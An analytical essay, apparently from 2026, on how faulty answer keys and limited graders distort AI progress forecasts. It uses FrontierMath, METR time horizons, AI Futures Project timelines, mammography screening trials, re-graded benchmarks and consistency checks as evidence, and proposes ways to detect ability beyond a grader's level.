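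Todd may also have misdated his forecast. He describes his 32% as a forecast for the end of 2026, but the panel's main FrontierMath question covered scores on 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The median expert predicted 31% for the first date, which fits Todd's remark that he was "more bullish than most". If his 32% was also for that date, he missed by about 9 points instead of 62.

The experts' forecasts give a better estimate of how much errors in the answer key contributed to the forecasts being late. The experts saw a starting score of 19% from April 2025, which would have been about 33% with a correct key. The table shows what they would have predicted if they had seen 33% and expected the same growth in log-odds.

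| Date | Experts' median forecast | Same growth from the corrected start | Score on the corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 49% | about 71% (estimated) |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 72% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 86% | 94% by September 2026 |

Extending the experts' first two forecasts in a straight line in log-odds gives 39% for September 2026. Starting from the corrected score would have raised this to 58%. The actual score was 94%, so faults in the answer key account for 19 points of the 55-point gap, or about a third (about a quarter in log-odds). These shares assume that the faults affected every model equally and that experts would have expected the same growth from the higher start. Even with a perfect key, the experts' forecasts would probably have been far too low.

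The choice of version also changes how many years late the forecast looks. A model that scores 94% on the new version would get about 54% on the old key. The experts expected roughly that level at the end of 2027, so AI arrived about 15 months early. On the new version, AI had passed the experts' forecast for the end of 2030 by June 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro had 87.7%, so the forecast looks more than four years late.

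Under the panel's rules, the experts' forecast of 75% for the end of 2030 may eventually count as too high, even though AI had passed that level on correctly marked problems years before. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the Institute is supposed to have someone test models on the original version from April 2025, where no system can score much above 57% without matching the mistakes in the answer key. The rules allow for an independent judgement if the original test can't be used, so this may not happen.

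Analysts at the time mistook some errors in the benchmark for limits of the models. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined every run of every model it had and found that together the models had solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI guessed that repeated runs of these models would never get beyond 70%. The share of problems later found free of errors was also 57%. That may be partly a coincidence, since a model can get credit on a faulty problem if the fault doesn't affect the answer. But many of the problems that seemed out of reach had a wrong answer in the key or a mistake in the question.

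A forecast could also be right for a reason the forecaster didn't know. The forecasting website Metaculus asked 293 people whether AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2026 (Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*). The faulty key made that score unattainable, but the answer would have been no even with a correct key, on which the best model would have scored about 71%.

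Two other things could have distorted the series. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text on each problem because more models were reaching the limit. Some of the increase from 29% in August to 40.7% in December may come from that change. OpenAI also has access to most of the solutions, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared results on problems whose solutions OpenAI could and couldn't see. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems with visible solutions and 42% of the others, but in Tier 4 it solved 25% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that leaked answers caused the surprise, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

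### Why forecasters expected too little

Todd gives two main reasons why his forecasts were late. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one. Progress then followed the faster trend. He also gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

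His second reason was that he misread low scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%, but he now thinks it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. This fits the change in log-odds, which is 0.71 from 2% to 4%, 0.20 from 10% to 12% and 0.81 from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds two points a year to a low score will predict progress much too late even if the grader makes no mistakes.

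Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. His forecast that AI would complete six-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. But the panel's survey on LiveCodeBench Pro ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, so his 23% forecast for that test was still much too low late in the year.

The experts' written reasons also suggest that graders did not make the forecasts late. Murphy and colleagues sort the arguments about FrontierMath into recent progress, the likely path of the progress curve, computing power used while answering, training data, the suitability of current models, and companies' incentives. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical" that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Another panel member thought the fastest progress was over and the curve was about to flatten.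 Nobody in the published summary argued that correct answers were being marked wrong because of the answer key.

Some forecasts were out of date almost as soon as people made them. The panel's survey on software tasks opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a new figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours.

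Old data also lowered the AI Digest revenue forecast. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion a year included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, well below the $30.4 billion the companies reached, so most of the error came from expecting too little growth.

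*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a case where the test itself had become a poor guide. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied slightly under 20 hours by December. Cotra set her median forecast at 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. Some forecasters soon adopted a doubling time of four months, which would have implied 40 hours.

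In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the range covers about 14 months of progress, and a forecaster couldn't place the model on the trend more precisely than that.

The range was so wide because METR was running out of long tasks. Only 19 software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also guessed how long people would need for many of the longest tasks instead of timing them. This task ceiling makes the estimate less certain in both directions, but doesn't necessarily make it too low.

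Cotra raised her forecast for AI agents' time horizon to more than 100 hours by the end of the year, partly because agents had done some well-specified software projects that would take people weeks or months. She doubted that METR could build enough new tasks to measure a time horizon that long. If it can't, nobody will be able to score the revised forecast properly.

Her best-known forecast ran late, but a missed answer on a benchmark couldn't have delayed it, because it didn't use test scores. She estimated when AI would match human abilities by extending trends in computing power and comparing them with the brain, and her estimate centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says this date no longer seems plausible, although it hasn't been settled.

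### Forecasts that were on time or too early

Some forecasts were late and others weren't, though the same grader settled them all. The FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The panel's median member of the public had predicted 27% and its median expert 31%. The AI Digest respondents had predicted 40%, and Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* shows an estimate of 42.4%. Errors in the answer key affected all these forecasts equally, so they can't explain the difference.

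The accurate forecasts were partly lucky, though, because the fault made the AI Digest respondents' forecast look better than it was. If they had seen o3's score corrected from 24% to 42% and had expected the same growth in log-odds, they would have predicted about 61%. The corrected result was probably about 71%.

SWE-bench Verified may show the same effect more strongly. Respondents predicted a best score of 88%, but the actual best was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had capped the score, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5–10% of tasks and models had collectively solved 87%. OpenAI later audited tasks that models often failed and found that some had overly narrow tests, which makes a grading problem more plausible. If the tests rejected correct solutions, they lowered the score used to judge the forecast and made the forecast look too early.

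*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the group now called the AI Futures Project, was among the forecasts that predicted the fastest progress. Todd cites the group's estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event predicted for two years after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. Todd still considers it one of the most accurate forecasts. It was too slow on revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

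People have also expected too much from AI when the outcome was simple to measure. In METR's randomised trial with software developers, economists and machine-learning experts predicted that AI would save a lot of time, but it slowed the work down. That result didn't depend on anyone judging quality. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Todd thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic as well, with their six-month predictions usually coming true in six to 18 months.

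### What moved the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts in both directions. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) used two models to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. In April 2025, Eli Lifland's median dates from the two models were 2027 and 2028. Changes to the models in May moved his medians to 2029 and 2030.

In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presented the group's new model, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old models did. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

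The forecasts then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and he now expected them to double every four months instead of every 5.5. He also changed his mind about how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to do 80% of the time, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling, that change is worth about six months:

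log₂(3) × 4 months ≈ 6.3 months

So a large part of this revision came from one expert's opinion of a model's work. He thought the test results understated what the model's ability meant for real coding. This is closer to Manheim's concern than anything in the table of scored forecasts, but nobody can yet check his opinion against the arrival of an Automated Coder.

The November 2026 revision was larger, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. On this measure, events were about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the group had judged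 that overall progress was behind the scenario.

All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, previously gave even odds of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

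Several simpler calculations gave similar dates. Extending the recent pace of progress gave a date before the end of 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research it had automated gave late 2027. Staff reports of their own speed-up gave the latest date, mid-2028. If false credit in these reports were driving the forecast, they would probably give the earliest date, but that calculation also assumed a growth curve that Lifland and colleagues think may be too slow.

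The December 2025 model therefore seems to have erred mainly in estimating how much AI would speed up its own development. METR's published estimate relies partly on benchmark scores, so graders could still have affected its size. But Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Anthropic's version is modelled on, allows for known errors in an answer key by treating the highest achievable score as full marks. The FrontierMath errors could have distorted such an index only before people found them.

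### Forecasts about work that experts judge

The large misses on Cybench, LiveCodeBench Pro, revenue and open mathematics problems show that forecasts can be very late without a grader ceiling. The faulty FrontierMath answer key made one series of forecasts look even later, and probably accounts for about a quarter to a third of the surprise in that series. The record is much less informative about medicine, law and research judgement, where Manheim expects forecasts to be latest. Forecasting groups prefer questions with clear answers, so they have resolved few questions about work that only experts can judge.

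OpenAI's risk ratings are one exception, because the company's own staff decide them. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast whether four ratings would rise during 2025, but OpenAI dropped the one for persuasion in April. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which had about a 12% chance of happening if the forecasts were well calibrated and the ratings independent. The respondents may have set their chances slightly too low, but three decisions by one company can't show that grading by experts made forecasts later than grading by programs did.

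Software maintainers' grading of AI work gives the sceptics some evidence. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog cites a METR estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when test programs graded its work, but about 8 minutes when maintainers did. The gap is 2.6 doublings, or 11 to 16 months if the time horizon doubles every four to six months. A forecaster who relied on the test programs would therefore be about a year too early in predicting when AI could do work that maintainers accept. This comparison depends on how METR converted approval rates into task lengths, and the maintainers may have rejected some good work.

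When experts have to approve a result, the date it counts as a success can also depend on how fast they read. Todd says it could take several years to formally validate the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. By contrast, the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its announcement. A forecast of when mathematicians would accept the Navier–Stokes result could be right even if AI had solved the problem years earlier.

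Vague questions make judged forecasts harder to score. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year in games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. The mathematics prediction had seemed clearly settled but looked more ambiguous on closer inspection. The forecaster also relied heavily on two AI models to score the predictions, so anyone using the results must also trust those models' judgement.

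The expert panel will provide a more direct test at the end of 2030, when its members vote on whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. "Rapid" means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress, in which AI is still a capable assistant, a 28% chance. The voters will be the same kind of people who made the forecasts. If AI has by then surpassed them in ways they can't recognise, they may vote for moderate progress and conclude that their forecasts were about right.

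## How to detect ability above the grader's level

In mathematics, a proof checker can show whether a proof that experts doubt is correct, but most fields have no such tool. To find out whether a system in those fields has ability the graders missed or only seems to, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the original graders' opinion of the answer. They can study how the system solved easier tasks, wait for later events to confirm or refute its answers, have a stronger grader mark the same answers again, or check whether the answers contradict one another.

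### Reading how systems solved easy tasks

Two systems can both solve every task on an easy test even if one goes straight to the solution and the other tries several wrong approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tests whether such differences predict how well systems do on harder tasks.

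The researchers recreated saturation with existing models and tests. They grouped models by the half-year they were released in and used each group to make predictions about the next. A question counted as easy if the three best older models all got it right, and as hard otherwise. For each newer model, they took up to 100 easy questions and kept the transcripts of its correct answers, including reasoning and tool use. They then predicted the model's ability on the hard questions from these transcripts alone.

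The most accurate method compared transcripts in pairs. An AI judge, chosen from the three best older models, read two correct solutions to the same question and guessed which came from the more capable model. The researchers had already measured the older models' ability and used comparisons among those models to convert the judge's guesses into ability estimates. Across 16 newer models and four fields (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity), the estimates had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the easy-question scores.

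Because these are squared errors, the typical error shrank by a factor of only about 2.3. The baseline is also easy to beat. It assigns every new model the average ability of the older ones, because perfect scores on easy questions can't separate them. Extending the trend would probably have beaten it too.

Still, the judge was often weaker than the models it compared, and its errors didn't grow as newer models moved further ahead of the best older one. This suggests that a grader can sometimes detect ability above its own. But the method was less reliable in earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested.

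| Field and period | Error, judging in pairs | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Science, late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics, early 2025 | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Mathematics, early 2026 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The method failed most in early 2025, on the first models in the study that reason step by step before answering. The judge underestimated the mathematical ability of five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If one unit adds 1 to the log-odds of solving a question, a model with a predicted success rate of 50% would have succeeded 89–95% of the time. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the squared error by only about half. The method therefore missed much of the progress at a time when progress was unusually fast.

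Reading more transcripts doesn't always help. In mathematics in early 2026, the error grew as the judge read more of them, probably because the judge kept making the same kind of mistake.

Transcripts from coding and cybersecurity predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from mathematics and science did. Perhaps researchers could also use coding transcripts to estimate a system's ability in fields without a checker, such as medicine or law. The experiment didn't test this, because its mathematics and science questions had answer keys. The choice of field matters, since transcripts from mathematics and science predicted coding and cybersecurity ability poorly.

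### Waiting for outcomes

In medicine, later events can show whether an AI's judgement was right. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI, while in the other group the AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them spot suspicious areas. The researchers then counted the cancers that screening missed but doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening, or within two years of her last one.

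The table gives the results. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

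A test that used radiologists' original readings as its answer key could have marked some of the AI's correct detections as errors. In an earlier study, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues ran an AI system on the scans of 429 women whom radiologists had cleared but who developed cancer before their next screening. The AI gave 143 scans its highest risk score. On 83 of those, it had marked the right place, and radiologists who looked again could see at least slight signs of cancer. If the original readings were the key, all 83 would count as false alarms, and a worse system that missed them would score higher.

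The same study may include some of the cancers Manheim imagines, which no doctor can see. On 260 of the 429 scans, radiologists found no sign of cancer even when they knew about the later diagnosis. The AI gave 47 of these its highest score. It gives that score to about a tenth of all scans, so chance alone would produce about 26. The excess could have another cause, such as dense breast tissue, which makes cancers harder to see and may also raise the AI's score. But *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* found raised AI scores in the breast that later developed cancer, on scans taken four to six years before anyone detected it. Dense tissue is a less likely explanation there, because it usually affects both breasts.

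However, most of the AI's alarms are false. According to *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, slightly under 90% of the scans with risk scores in the top 5% show no cancer. Radiologists who dismissed all of these alarms would usually be right, and only later diagnoses can show which dismissals were wrong.

Outcome labels can also be missing when experts reject the AI's advice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women in Germany. If a radiologist read a scan as normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. They rejected the other 1,156. Unless another radiologist found the scan suspicious, nobody examined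 the women in the rejected cases further, so any cancer would be found only later. A fast-growing cancer would probably appear within a year or two, but a slow one might not.

Even a confirmed diagnosis doesn't show that finding the cancer helped the patient. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but later diagnoses fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. So most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have appeared before the next screening, and some may never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths nor the detection of harmless cancers. The trial also tested radiologists and AI together, so it doesn't show what the AI could do alone.

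By the time outcomes are known, the system being tested may be out of date. The trial finished enrolling women in December 2022, and these results were published in January 2026. By then a newer version of its AI was available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two versions on stored scans. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the old version. For cancers that screening had missed, the share stayed at about 45%. A test built only from cancers that screening had found would have shown clear progress, even though there was none on the missed cancers, which matter most for detecting superhuman ability. This is closer to what sceptics expect than to what Manheim expects, though some of the missed cancers may not have been visible on the scans.

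### Re-grading stored answers

Researchers can also store a system's answers and have a better grader mark them years later. Any change in score then comes from the grading. If researchers run the system again instead, as on the corrected FrontierMath, luck, settings and wording can also change the score.

If the new grader makes no mistakes, a system's score changes by

pb − (1 − p)a

where p is again the true success rate, and b and a are the old grader's rates of missed and false credit. A rise means that the old grader hid ability, and a fall means that it gave too much credit. To measure progress, however, researchers have to re-grade at least two generations of systems. Suppose an old and a new system both scored 60%. If re-grading raises the old one to 62% and the new one to 75%, the first grader hid 13 points of progress. If both rise to 75%, it hid ability but no progress.

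The best example comes from SciCode, a test in which models write programs for research problems in science and mathematics. Scores had levelled off near 60%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had only tied its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists work through the test and found 192 faults that could make the grader reject a correct solution. Recognising 78% of them took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics. On the corrected test, 12 models' scores on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%.

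Those scores came from new answers, but Hu and colleagues also re-graded GPT-5.5's original ones. Steps marked correct rose from 160 to 200 out of 287, and complete problems from 13 to 25 out of 64, even though a few answers lost credit. Re-grading therefore accounts for 40 of the 113 steps that GPT-5.5 gained on the corrected test.

Much of the remaining gain probably came from clearer questions. One problem asked for a standard way of splitting a matrix into two factors, but didn't say which of two valid sign conventions to use. The key accepted only one, and the corrected question specifies it. An old answer with the other sign would still be marked wrong under the corrected key, although it was a reasonable answer to the original question. A re-grading study therefore needs a grader who accepts answers that are correct under any valid reading of the original question.

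The SciCode results also show that a faulty grader can badly distort comparisons between models. Kimi K3 ranked first of the 12 models on individual steps before the corrections and tenth afterwards. Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences may be luck.

Re-grading can introduce errors, so a lower score after re-grading does not prove that the earlier progress was illusory. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-graded stored records from τ²-bench, a test of AI agents in customer service. New grading criteria for the airline tasks changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. For the telecom tasks, the grading program misread four files and rebuilt the simulated environment without the customer's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program reported no failure.

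In another case, re-grading closed a general-purpose agent's 13-point deficit against a specialised agent on a public leaderboard for airline tasks. The grader had scored only about half of the general agent's conversations, because the agent often ended them in a way that didn't trigger grading, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded the rest under the same rules, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%.

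Liu recommends keeping the grader's version fixed, publishing the old and new verdicts side by side, reporting the share of attempts the grader scored, and recording who took each action. The last point matters because many stored records listed the grader's actions as the agent's.

In a field such as medicine, researchers also need to hide from the new grader which system wrote each answer and when, because people may expect newer systems to be better. They should include some answers from cases with known outcomes, to estimate how often the new grader is wrong. This check is especially important if the new grader is an AI model, which might give recent systems higher scores for their style rather than their ability.

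### Looking for contradictions

If a system gives two answers that can't both be true, a tester knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing which. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using this to test systems that people can no longer grade. The tester chooses questions whose answers must be related in a known way, asks each one separately, and counts how often the answers violate that relationship.

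Their main example was Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling isn't possible, rotating the board doesn't change who should win, yet the engine sometimes gave the rotated position a different rating. Among 200,000 such positions, the two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A chess novice could recognise these as mistakes without knowing the right rating. When the engine searched eight times as many positions before answering, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. In this case, consistency improved as the engine got stronger, even well above the human level.

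Contradictions also put a limit on accuracy. Suppose a system sees each medical case twice, in different wording, and gives conflicting diagnoses for a share d of the cases. At least one of the two diagnoses is wrong each time, so

average error rate ≥ d / 2

If d is 20%, the system can't be right more than 90% of the time, so an expert panel that scores it at 95% must be marking some wrong answers as right. But the rule can't show that a low score is too low, because a system that never contradicts itself could be right about everything or wrong about everything.

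The same rule applies to graders. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts who compared chatbot answers for one well-known dataset agreed about 80% of the time. If each comparison had a right answer, two experts who disagree on 20% of cases must be wrong at least 10% of the time on average. Disagreement is therefore evidence of flawed grading, even when no better grader is available. But some disagreement about chatbot answers may be a matter of taste.

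Later work shows why consistency is a risky substitute for accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested AI forecasts of world events against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. On one set of questions, models that broke a rule about conditional probabilities more badly also tended to make less accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92. For another rule, the correlation was only 0.14. Part of the link may exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

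The researchers then adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The forecasts broke the targeted rules less often but didn't reliably become more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks without knowing anything. Training a system to be consistent could therefore make the check useless.

Models can also be consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies mistakes that a model repeats in all 15 further attempts at a question, so asking again wouldn't expose them. In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found a link between consistency and known mistakes across different models. But within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict where the model would go wrong, so a doctor couldn't use it to decide which answers to trust.

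### A forecast test

None of these methods directly shows whether graders make forecasts late. Forecasters could test that by registering predictions now for two sets of tasks, one judged by experts and one checked by outcomes, and later comparing the forecast errors. The two sets have to be about equally difficult, both for people and for current AI, or the comparison would mostly reflect differences between fields.

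Comparing the misses directly could still mislead, because a grader ceiling makes forecasts of expert-graded scores look too high. Researchers would do better to grade the same tasks both ways, by expert judgment and by outcomes. They could then randomly divide forecasters into two groups and show one group the past expert scores and the other the past outcome-based scores. Both groups would predict the outcome-based score of the best system at a set date.

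The three views predict different results, illustrated here with invented numbers.

| If this view is right | Forecast after seeing expert grades | Forecast after seeing outcomes | Actual outcome-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts hide progress | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Experts give false credit | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Grader limits matter little | 80% | 80% | 88% |

Both groups' forecasts may be wrong because AI progress speeds up or slows down unexpectedly. That affects both groups equally, so the difference between them shows the effect of the grading. If forecasts typically vary by 15 points, about 140 people per group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts would be large enough.

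Breast screening is a good place to start, because hospitals already have scans with both the radiologists' readings and the later diagnoses. New systems could be tested on these scans as soon as they are released, without waiting years for patients to fall ill. The scans would have to stay secret, since a system trained on them could repeat the diagnoses from memory. The recorded diagnoses may also be incomplete, as Eisemann and colleagues point out, because doctors may never have followed up a cancer that only the AI would have suspected.

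Research ideas would be a useful second field. Si and colleagues tested such ideas by having researchers carry them out. Predictions about world events would be a third. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks based on questions that events will settle by 2028. Experts could grade the reasoning behind AI answers to those questions now, and the forecasters could register their predictions before the results are known.
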